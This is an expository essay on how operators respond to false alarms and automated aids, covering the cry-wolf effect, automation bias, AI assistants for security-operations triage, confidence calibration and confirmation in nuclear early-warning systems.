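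The 70% figure is an average across laboratory tasks, and later results do not all fit a simple relationship between reliability and benefit. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which people ignored both high-reliability and low-reliability warning sounds. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often with warnings that had different false-alarm rates. In another study, false alarms even helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real danger.

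The figure is particularly hard to apply to computer security because reliability in this research usually means the share of an aid's judgements that are correct, not its precision. The detector in the previous section's worked example would easily pass a 70% test, although it would seem almost always wrong to its operators. In the chemical plant, overall accuracy varied only from about 61% to 76%, while precision varied from 10% to 90%.

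### Alarms that operators can check

Students in the first chemical plant experiment could not tell a true alarm from a false one, but analysts usually can if they take the time. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't order supplies.

This almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues had expected students to ignore most alarms when only 10% were true, but no student ignored 90% or more. Most checked nearly every alarm, and they made the correct decision on 98% of alarms. When 70% of alarms were true, students made the correct decision on only 82%, because they accepted more alarms without checking. Students were more willing to risk a needless response than a missed fault, even though the same points were at stake.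 When 90% of alarms were true, many accepted a 10% risk of responding needlessly, but when 10% were true, few accepted a 10% risk of missing a fault.

The checks took time from other work. In the three groups with the lowest precision, students ordered supplies about 61 times per block of 100 containers, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, each check took nearly twice as long, about 14 seconds, but still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. In a fourth experiment, adding another task increased the workload and changed how students responded, even though they could still check.

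Workload may therefore matter more than mistrust in a SOC. An analyst who could check each alert in a few seconds might well check them all, even if most were false. If each check takes ten minutes and thousands of alerts arrive each day, the analyst has to ignore some, however much they trust the detector.

### Air traffic control and tornado warnings

The most important field evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. About 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres. The study found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true ones or reacted more slowly, as would be expected if they had learned to disregard the system.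 Those centres did have more alerts without a response, but the study found no sign that these were true alerts. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

This is strong evidence that false alarms don't inevitably make professionals careless. It also weakens the suggestion in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* that controllers might come to disregard such a system. But controllers have advantages over SOC analysts. They watch the same aircraft as the system, so they can judge an alert almost at once and often don't need it. In addition, more than half of their alerts were true. The result fits the chemical plant experiments, in which the cry-wolf effect was strong when participants couldn't check the alarms and nearly absent when they could.

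The public usually has less information to check a tornado warning against, and the evidence on how people respond to false alarms is mixed. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the cry-wolf effect, told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that a lot of research "hints toward" people becoming more reluctant to respond after too many false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, was one standard deviation higher.

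Survey results conflict on whether behaviour explains this. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. People in that study who believed that more warnings were false were more likely to take shelter. In both studies, people's beliefs about the ratio bore little relation to the real figure, which makes it harder to see how the ratio would affect them through conscious distrust. Death records measure the outcome that matters most but can't show who heard a warning and ignored it, and surveys that cover this rely on what people say they did or would do.

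Individual accidents show that the effect can be fatal. In April 2016, three fishermen drowned off Scotland when their boat, the *Louisa*, flooded. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* reports that the crew had switched off the boat's flood alarms because false alarms kept waking them. Such cases don't show how common the effect is, but they do show that it can become dangerous when operators switch an alarm off. A crew that only doubts an alarm can still decide to respond when it sounds in a real flood.

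### Automation bias and complacency

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and depend on a system too much. Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) use Meyer's terms to link errors of commission to too much compliance and errors of omission to too much reliance.

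In the best-known experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, some with a computer aid that pointed out events and some without. The researchers told students with the aid that the gauges were completely reliable but the aid was not. The aid occasionally missed an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Many also followed the aid when its advice was wrong and the gauges contradicted it. When the aid worked properly, however, students with it responded correctly more often than those without it.

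Wrong advice may be more harmful than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and Sebok let people get used to a decision aid that worked perfectly, then made it fail. Accuracy fell much further among participants who got wrong advice than among those who got none. People who receive no advice at least have a reason to look at the problem themselves.

A common explanation for errors of omission is complacency, in which an operator is too content with a system to check it properly. Alberdi and colleagues argue that designers use this explanation too readily. They cite Neville Moray's objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be a fault in the tool. Wickens and Dixon likewise argue that people who know an aid is imperfect may still choose to depend on it so they can concentrate on something else. On this view, limited attention can make it as rational to depend on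 a flawed system as to ignore one.

Alberdi and colleagues based much of their argument on their own study of breast cancer screening, in which specialists examined X-ray images using software that marked suspicious areas. Earlier studies had found that, on average, the software either helped or made no difference. The new analysis showed that it reduced some specialists' errors on some cases but increased errors elsewhere, even among specialists who said they mistrusted it.

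One possible reason is that explaining each false prompt leaves less time to search the rest of the image, which could cause a specialist to miss a cancer even if they don't trust the software at all. Another is that a specialist who would have been cautious about a borderline feature might wait to see whether the software marks it, and not recall the patient if it doesn't. Some specialists might also take the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer, although the designers intended the marks only to draw attention. Telling specialists to be more vigilant would probably do little about the time lost to false prompts.

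Nobody seems to be immune to these errors. Mosier and colleagues found both kinds among professional pilots before the experiments with students. In the review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not cure it, and that it appears mainly when people have several tasks at once. Personality is a less reliable guide, since high scorers on the complacency scale in Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment did better than low scorers. Managers who want to predict where automation bias will occur should probably look first at how busy people are.

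### Distrust that spreads

Distrust of one system can also affect another. In *Experimental Investigation of Simultaneous Use of Automation and Alert Systems*, Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues (2014) had 40 students search for letters on one screen while an automated system steered a vehicle along a line on another. The automation sometimes failed for ten seconds, during which the students had to steer. A separate alert system flashed a red frame to warn them. In one trial it flashed for every failure, in another it missed half of them, and in a third it flashed for every failure but also gave as many false alarms as correct ones. After each trial, the students rated their trust in each system separately.

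Both misses and false alarms lowered trust in the alert system. Misses also lowered trust in the automation, although it had failed no more often than before. False alarms did not lower trust in the automation, but they slowed the students' response to the last true alert, consistent with the cry-wolf effect. The automation's failures did not reduce trust in the alert system. In a second experiment with 38 students, the effect of misses on trust in the automation was weaker and marginally significant (*p* = 0.06).

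Maehigashi and colleagues concluded that the students had confused the two kinds of trust. Another explanation is that the same fault in the automation did more harm when the alert system missed it, because the vehicle left the line before the student noticed and the student lost more points. Either way, adding a poor monitor to a sound system may make people trust the sound system less.

In the second experiment, students watched the automation fail either once or five times before the alert system was switched on. Those who had seen one failure trusted the automation more and responded more slowly to the first true alert. A good record can therefore delay the response to a rare failure, even when the alarm works.

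### AI advisers

Researchers have begun to test whether the same patterns appear with AI advisers. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, built a simulated SOC in which an AI tool gave recommendations for triaging alerts, some of them deliberately misleading. One group of participants accepted more and more recommendations as the session went on, and decided faster. Others, after misleading recommendations early in the session, kept checking the tool and overriding it even when it was later correct. Participants were also more likely to accept assertively worded recommendations than hedged ones, even if they had been sceptical before.

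This experiment is weak evidence that early errors have lasting effects. Not all the participants were professional analysts, and Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part or how large the effects were. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, everyone was exposed to the early errors, and the difference between the groups must have come from something else, such as how suspicious people were to begin with or whether they noticed the errors. If early errors do have lasting effects, a SOC should be careful about introducing a tool before tuning it.

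People who say they distrust an AI adviser may still rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies and highlights one by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which people saw an AI adviser make mistakes. They then rated it as less trustworthy, but their reliance on its advice fell less than their ratings did. None of the other five studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so it is too early to say how general the pattern is. The finding is still a reason to doubt surveys in which analysts say they are sceptical of an AI tool, because they may be following its advice anyway.

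### False alarms on purpose

In almost all of these studies, false alarms came from chance or from an experimenter. In his essay on the missing badge, Schneier pointed out that an adversary can also cause confusion or false alarms on purpose. Breznitz had made a similar distinction in *Cry Wolf* between "naive" dangers, such as storms, and "cynical" ones, in which an opponent can take advantage of how people react to warnings. An intruder, for example, may benefit if earlier false alarms have led guards to ignore new ones.

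This limits how far the evidence from weather and air traffic applies to security. It also changes the calculation about fixed policies, which assumed that the share of true alarms doesn't depend on what the operator does. If an SOC ignores every alarm of a certain kind, an attacker who learns this can hide among them. Checking a random sample of those alarms would look wasteful under the earlier calculation, but it would mean that an attacker could no longer count on going unnoticed.

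## What lets an analyst check an alert

In the chemical plant experiments, students who could check an alarm in eight seconds checked nearly every one. Analysts in a SOC need longer because they have to gather evidence from several systems.

### One alert, from ticket to verdict

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ticket from the SOC of a large university. On 6 July 2026, a sensor recorded a machine on the university's network connecting to a web address made up of four common words followed by trycloudflare.com. Such addresses belong to a service that lets people reach a computer inside a network from outside, through a "tunnel". The service has ordinary uses, but attackers have used it to control machines they have broken into.

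The analyst sees a severity level ("warning"), the network addresses of the two machines, the rule that matched, the time, and links to articles about the attackers. The ticket also includes a recommendation to investigate or to confirm that the traffic is legitimate. The rule matched correctly, but the analyst can't tell from the ticket whether the alert is a sign of an attack or a benign trigger.

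To check the alert, the analyst consults four kinds of source. Threat intelligence services show whether anyone has linked the outside address to attacks. The SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects logs from across the organisation, shows which internal address contacted it at the time of the alert. Networks assign internal addresses temporarily, so the analyst next looks up which device held that address at that moment. A register of devices then gives the owner. Two of the researchers worked regular shifts in this SOC and found that much of a shift consisted of copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into the next and waiting.

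Judging the alert takes a small fraction of the time. Suppose the outside address has a clean reputation and the device belongs to a student. The tunnel could still be harmful, but the analysts know that students run their own devices on this network and that such tunnels are ordinary there. They closed at least 15 alerts from this rule as benign during the study. The same knowledge could lead them to dismiss an intruder's tunnel on a student's laptop, because the lookups might give identical results.

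Finally, the analyst writes a report with the verdict, the evidence and any recommended action, attaches screenshots of the sources, and closes the ticket. The analyst remains responsible for the decision even if a machine supplied wrong information.

### The cost of checking

That responsibility limits how much a machine can help. Banstola and colleagues point out that automation defeats its purpose if checking the machine's answer takes more effort than solving the ticket by hand.

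Suppose a ticket takes *m* minutes by hand, and getting and checking the machine's answer takes *c* minutes. Let *q* be the share of answers that the analyst accepts after checking. If the analyst has to start again whenever an answer fails, the average time with the machine is *c* + (1 − *q*)*m*. This is less than *m* only if *c* is less than *qm*. For a 15-minute ticket and a machine whose answers pass 80% of the time, getting and checking the answer must take less than 12 minutes.

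If an analyst has to repeat every lookup to check the machine's work, the machine saves no time, even if it is always right. Making checks faster can also save more time than making the machine more accurate. In this example, raising the pass rate from 80% to 95% saves an average of 2.25 minutes per ticket, while cutting a ten-minute check to five minutes saves five.

An analyst can also save time by not checking alerts at all. A faster SOC is therefore good evidence of useful help from the machine only if analysts still catch its mistakes.

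### What analysts want from an alarm

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 in seven centres. In the survey, 15 agreed that they often had to decide whether an automated alert was accurate, and 18 agreed that detection needs a human in the loop. The interviews help explain why these decisions are slow.

Some alarms come without a usable reason. One interviewee said that some commercial tools give only a one-sentence description and keep the logic behind it secret, and that such alarms get little respect. Analysts then have to inspect the raw network traffic, which they may be unable to read if it is encrypted.

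Other alarms lack context. One customer sold a kind of folding table called a "drop table", which is also a database command, so each sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Another SOC puzzled over a surge of unusual traffic until it learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the analysts. In a third case, analysts investigated heavy traffic to another company before discovering that their customer had just bought that company. To explain each of these alarms, the analysts needed one extra fact that a more sensitive detector would not have given them.

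Interviewees respected alarms more when they came from rules the interviewees had written for their own organisation and which combined several sources. This fits the State Department's experience with "Big Yellow Taxi". Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a useful alarm from these complaints and preferences.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reliable | Detection of a specific malicious activity, from features that do not change quickly |
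| Explainable | A reason that an analyst can understand without being an expert in AI |
| Analytical | Support for the analyst's own reasoning, such as data they can query |
| Contextual | Facts about the network, its devices and the business, such as working hours |
| Transferable | A design that each organisation can adapt to its own network |

Reliable alarms need fewer checks. Explanations, context and data that analysts can query make each check shorter, and a transferable design lets an organisation add its own context. These properties can conflict. A model that relies on a few stable features may be easier to understand but also easier for attackers to evade, so Alahmadi and colleagues suggest combining several narrow models.

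The list comes from interviews and is a well-grounded account of what analysts say they need, but the researchers did not test whether alarms with these properties lead to better decisions. They recruited participants through existing contacts, mostly in the security industry and mostly in the UK. Only two survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the advice about AI is largely extrapolated from complaints about older tools.

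### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Analysts may not always know why an alarm was false, even when they judge it correctly. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested this with 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC. For each of six cases from their SOC's records, the analysts decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. They had their usual tools and about five minutes a case, but could not consult colleagues or AI.

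Of the 72 answers, 60 (83%) had the correct verdict, nine had the wrong one and three had none. The analysts explained 57 of their correct verdicts, but only 22 of these explanations (39%) identified the true cause. As a result, 31% of all answers had both a correct verdict and a correct explanation.

| Case | Alarm | Correct verdicts, of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the organisation's own scanner | False | 12 | 8 |
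| Permitted developer traffic | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions from a Wi-Fi device | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script on a computer | True | 10 | 4 |

(The last column adds up to 23, one more than the total in the paper.)

The developer traffic was harmless because a firewall rule explicitly allowed it. The only analyst whose explanation passed had written "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", an operating system. That was not strictly wrong, but this SOC treats such downloads as real alerts because they can conceal an attack. An analyst who reached the right verdict this way would wrongly dismiss the next unapproved download.

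The 39% may understate how much the analysts understood. They wrote their explanations under time pressure, and the researchers rejected any that only repeated the alarm or said that everything was normal. The three people who marked the answers initially agreed on 82% of them, and one marker considered even "developer test" too vague.

The 83% figure is also uncertain. Moosmann and colleagues list the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true one because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, correct verdicts fall to 54 of 72, or 75%. Evidently, both researchers and analysts find it hard to establish whether an alert was true or false.

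Participants' experience and confidence did not reliably predict whether they could explain a verdict. The best performers compared several fields in the logs with the database of the organisation's devices. Many participants complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or that database. Putting a device's role in the alert would probably have helped more than collecting more data.

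### Analysts' verdicts as training labels

Alahmadi and colleagues recommend using analysts' feedback to improve detection models. Moosmann and colleagues do not discuss this use, but their results are a reason for caution. A model trained only on analysts' verdicts might learn to ignore traffic like the developers' without learning that a particular firewall rule made it acceptable. It could then ignore similar traffic that no rule allowed. Adding the analysts' explanations to the training data might not help, since most were wrong or vague.

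Mistaken verdicts also do more damage when attacks are rare. Excluding blank answers, the analysts wrongly confirmed five of 46 false alerts (11%) and wrongly dismissed four of 23 real ones (17%). If analysts made mistakes at these rates on 1,000 alerts, of which ten were real, they would label about eight real alerts and 108 false ones as real. The base-rate problem applies to analysts as well as automated detectors, so 93% of the "real" labels would be wrong.

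The 93% is only an illustration, because six hand-picked cases can't establish analysts' usual error rates and SOCs normally investigate further before they confirm an attack. Still, a SOC that wants to train a model on its analysts' verdicts should probably record the evidence behind each verdict and have a second analyst review a sample.

### An AI assistant in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the university SOC and built an AI assistant to take over the lookups. A language model selected a tool, such as a log search, received the result and selected the next tool, until it could draft a report in the SOC's usual format. The models ran on the SOC's own hardware, so sensitive data stayed inside the organisation. The tools were read-only, so the assistant could fetch tickets and search logs but not close a ticket or disable an account. A mistaken run could waste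 an investigation but not change the university's systems.

At first only the two embedded researchers used the assistant. In the last four months, the SOC's managers also let other analysts use it, but only more experienced ones, who were more likely to notice mistakes. The study covers 108 tickets that six of these analysts ran through the assistant. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst eventually filed.

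Analysts reused the draft's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%), 35 times almost word for word and 63 times in part. They kept its verdict in only 67% of cases and its recommended action in 69%. They seem to have trusted the assistant's evidence more than its judgement, an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity.

Many of the changed verdicts depended on local knowledge. The assistant classed 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were tunnel alerts like the one described above. None of the assistant's tools could show that tunnels were common on this network.

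In seven cases, the assistant's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues considered only one of these a clear error by the assistant. That ticket included a link to a known piece of malware as background, and the draft described the malware as if it were on the university's machine. Most of the others concerned traffic that the firewall had already blocked, and the researchers thought either verdict was defensible. The draft for another ticket included an invented web address, which the analyst discovered by asking where it had come from.

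These examples show that analysts read at least some of the drafts critically, but nobody independently investigated the same tickets, so it is unknown how often the final verdicts were right. Analysts deleted the assistant's recommended action in 34 reports and never added a stronger one. The assistant may have been overcautious, or the analysts may have been too quick to close tickets.

#### Screenshots as evidence

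The first version of the assistant reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The analysts had always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers changed the assistant to capture the page behind each lookup.

Analysts ran only three tickets through the assistant in the four weeks before this change, but used it for 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the deployment. The median similarity between draft and final report was 50% before the change and 96.7% after it. A report written from scratch typically scored about 50% because it named the same machines and rules as the draft. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later reports.

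The similarity figures are weak evidence because there were only three earlier tickets. The rise in use is stronger evidence, but the analysts were also getting used to the tool and adapting its instructions to their own habits. Drafts had a median similarity of 98.2% under instructions an analyst had written, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions.

Still, the screenshots probably helped. A language model can invent a claim about a lookup, and the analyst can't tell without repeating the lookup. The model in this system couldn't produce images, so a screenshot had to come from the source itself, and the analyst could check the claim against it at a glance.

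A screenshot proves only that the page existed, and the page may be irrelevant. In the malware case, the assistant looked up the malware's identifier in a public database. A screenshot of that result would be genuine, but it wouldn't be evidence that the malware was on the university's machine. The analyst still has to check that the assistant looked up the right thing and that the result supports the conclusion.

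#### How much time it saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant cut the time spent on a ticket by 30% to 50% for its three heaviest users, who handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The SOC had no record of how long tickets took without the assistant, so the comparison depends on the analysts' own estimates.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median with assistant | Own estimate by hand | Reported saving |
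|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 min | 10–20 min | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 min | About 15 min, up to 60 if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 min | 8 min if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 min a ticket |

The measured times include interruptions, so they probably overstate the time spent working. The figures for A2 and A3 suggest that the assistant saved time, although the analysts may have misjudged how long the work took before. A5's figures are ambiguous, because the assistant may have slowed the work down if most of this analyst's tickets were routine.

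Analysts also chose when to use the assistant and may have picked tickets that suited it. The study took place at one university, and the researchers who assessed the assistant had also built it and were available to adapt it. A commercial product in a busy company might do much worse.

The study also doesn't settle whether analysts will keep checking. Banstola and colleagues believe their observations ease the worry about overtrust, but they note that the assistant had no official status and that analysts used it at their own risk. Near the end, A2 said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the assistant). This kind of dependence may be sensible, but earlier experiments on automation bias suggest that people who depend on a tool this way are likely to let their checks lapse.

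### What a confidence score means

An analyst may use confidence scores to decide quickly which alerts need a careful check. A score of 90% means a 90% chance that the alert is real only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 90% of the alerts with a score of 90% turn out to be real, about 50% of those with a score of 50%, and so on. This differs from calibrated trust, which is a property of the person's attitude rather than of the machine's scores.

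The table below shows invented results for 1,000 alerts.

| Score shown | Alerts | Real threats | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 50% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

This detector puts the alerts in a useful order, but its scores are too high at every level. Engineers could use these results to change the three scores to 2%, 20% and 60%, without retraining the detector or changing the order of the alerts.

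Whether to act on a calibrated score depends on the costs of error. The previous section gave a threshold for responding to alarms, *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the cost of a needless response and *M* is the cost of a missed threat. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose using the same threshold for SOC alerts and showing analysts a recommendation based on it. If a miss costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

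With the corrected scores and the 9% threshold, the SOC would investigate the 200 alerts in the lower two rows of the table. If a needless investigation counts as 1 and a missed threat as 10, the total loss would be 140 for needless investigations plus 160 for 16 missed threats, or 300. If the SOC applied the same threshold to the original scores, it would investigate all 1,000 alerts, for a loss of 924. If it waited for a score of 90%, it would miss 46 threats, and the loss would be 480.

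Judging how bad a miss is compared with a needless investigation matters as much as calibration. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the threshold for investigating would be about 1%, so even the alerts with a 2% chance of being real would deserve investigation. If a SOC doesn't have time to investigate them all, its managers should know what risk they are accepting by skipping some.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their proposal on a public set of network traffic. One of their two detectors missed 27,400 attacks with a 50% threshold, but only 77 with calibrated scores and a 9% threshold. False alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. Because they changed the scores and the threshold together, the lower threshold may account for most of the improvement. They also added a safety rule to escalate uncertain alerts, defined as those scoring between 45% and 55%. All of those were already above the 9% threshold,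 so the rule could never change a decision.

More importantly, the simulation involved no analysts. The researchers assumed that people who saw uncalibrated scores would escalate only those above 70%. They plan to test this in a study with 40 participants but have not yet done so. The simulation supports the calculations about thresholds, but it is not evidence that better scores change how analysts behave.

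Calibration can also fail when a detector moves to a new network. Suppose a detector's scores are calibrated on test data in which half of all events are attacks. A score of 90% then means that an attack is nine times as likely as a harmless event to produce that score. On a network where one event in 1,000 is an attack, an event with the same score has a less than 1% chance of being an attack. A SOC should therefore check scores against its own past alerts, which again requires reliable verdicts on those alerts.

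### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a calibrated score does not let the analyst check a particular alert. An explanation might, but it could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite earlier research in which people overtrusted models that seemed easy to interpret, even when the predictions were unreliable.

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an AI system's recommendations. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. In the study, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. A confidence display showed how likely the recommendation was to be right. A written rationale gave the reasoning in two or three sentences. A counterfactual explanation described what would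 have changed the recommendation, for example if the outside address had not been on a list of known threats. A fourth, hybrid explanation showed the confidence display first and let participants open a written rationale.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
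| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Participants made better decisions with the hybrid and counterfactual explanations than with the other two types. The difference between the hybrid and counterfactual explanations was not statistically significant, but counterfactuals took the most time and effort. Written rationales were quick to read, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

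These results don't show whether the explanations helped participants judge the AI's recommendations or only persuaded them to accept more of the recommendations. Trust rose with accuracy, but Rajhans does not report how often the AI was right. If it was right 80% of the time, a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 80%, close to the best result in the study. Rajhans calls the trust measure "trust calibration", but it is a score on a trust questionnaire and was not compared with the AI's reliability. Every condition also included an explanation, so the experiment can't show that any of the four explanations was better than a recommendation alone.

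Participants changed their initial decision more often with the hybrid (23% of the time) than with the confidence display (12%). Rajhans treats this as a sign that they were adjusting their trust, but people also change their minds when a bad explanation persuades them. A better test would report results separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. A useful explanation should lead people to reject more of the incorrect ones without rejecting more of the correct ones.

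Another approach is to leave out the recommendation. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations which information is most useful for each kind of alert. It shows users the evidence for and against each possible type of attack and lets them decide. In an experiment with 13 people, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%.

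The assistant never recommended an answer, so participants could not have improved just by agreeing with it, although one-sided evidence could still have steered them. The assistant both selected the information and explained it, so either the selection or the explanation could have produced the improvement. Singh and colleagues trained the assistant on the choices of simulated analysts. None of the 13 participants was an expert, and experienced analysts may gain less because they already know where to look.

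## How early-warning centres confirm an alarm

Analysts in a SOC see real attacks from time to time, and they can usually spend several minutes on an alert. Officers who watch for a nuclear missile attack have neither advantage. No country has ever launched such an attack, so no officer has seen one, and nobody can measure how often the system would detect one. The officers also have very little time. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives the flight time of an intercontinental missile as about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine could arrive sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts that the officers depend on.

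The officers do get plenty of practice with harmless events, from which they can learn to recognise a false alarm but not an attack. American satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor, but other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar infrared signals. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, US command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or about two a week. They held another 3,703 routine ones, for example after engineers had repositioned a sensor.

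Early-warning systems are also useful when they raise no alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* argues that their more important role has been to reassure American and Russian leaders that they were not under attack. The absence of an alarm should reassure a leader only if the system would probably have detected a real attack.

### A second source of a different kind

Warning centres try to confirm an alarm with a second type of sensor. In the US system of 1980, satellites would detect a missile shortly after launch. Radars would then pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes and intercontinental missiles several minutes later. The satellites respond to heat, while the radars track solid objects, so a false signal on one, such as a hot spot that resembles a missile motor or debris that resembles a missile on radar, should not appear on the other. Hart and Goldwater call this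 "dual phenomenology" and describe it as an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

A false alarm on 3 October 1979 shows why one source is not enough to confirm an attack. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), sent to Brzezinski the same day, reports that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. The supposed missile was due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The radar had detected an old rocket body in a low orbit. "High confidence" presumably meant that the track closely matched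 a missile's, not that the object was likely to be a missile.

Four command posts shared the checking of alarms. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, received data from every sensor, analysed it and sent the results to the other three: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four. For missiles launched from submarines, officers outside NORAD could therefore compare NORAD's results with data that had not passed through its computers.

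If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers held a missile display conference by telephone. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people and started precautions to help forces survive an attack. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

### What confirmation is worth

To illustrate confirmation with invented numbers, suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is one in a million, and each of two sensors has a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In a billion periods there would be 1,000 attacks. The first sensor would detect 950 of them and raise about 1,000,000 false alarms. After one alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore only about 0.1%.

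If the sensors' errors are independent, the second will confirm about 902 of the 950 real alarms but only about 1,000 of the million false ones. The chance of an attack after both alarms is then 47%, about 500 times the chance after one alarm but still less than half.

If the second sensor stays silent, the chance of an attack falls to about one in 21,000, because the sensor would miss about 48 of the 950 real attacks and stay silent during about 999,000 of the false alarms. This holds only if the sensor is working and has had time to detect the missile.

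The benefit of a second alarm shrinks quickly if the same fault can cause errors in both sensors. This is called a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. The table shows the chance of an attack after two alarms if some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of an attack after two alarms |
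|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

If half of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second, the second alarm adds almost nothing. Even a 1% overlap removes most of the benefit. A designer who wants reliable confirmation may therefore gain more by giving two mediocre sensors separate power supplies, computers and communications lines than by improving two sensors that share any of these.

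The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a crisis, an officer might reasonably put the chance at one in 1,000. One alarm would then raise it to 49%, and two alarms would raise it to 64%, even with the 50% overlap. Faulty equipment is therefore much more dangerous during a crisis than at quieter times.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. According to PBS, screens at the Pentagon and its backup centre showed it too. The National Security Archive reports that 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memorandum to Carter, and Odom (1979) forwarded that memorandum to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*.

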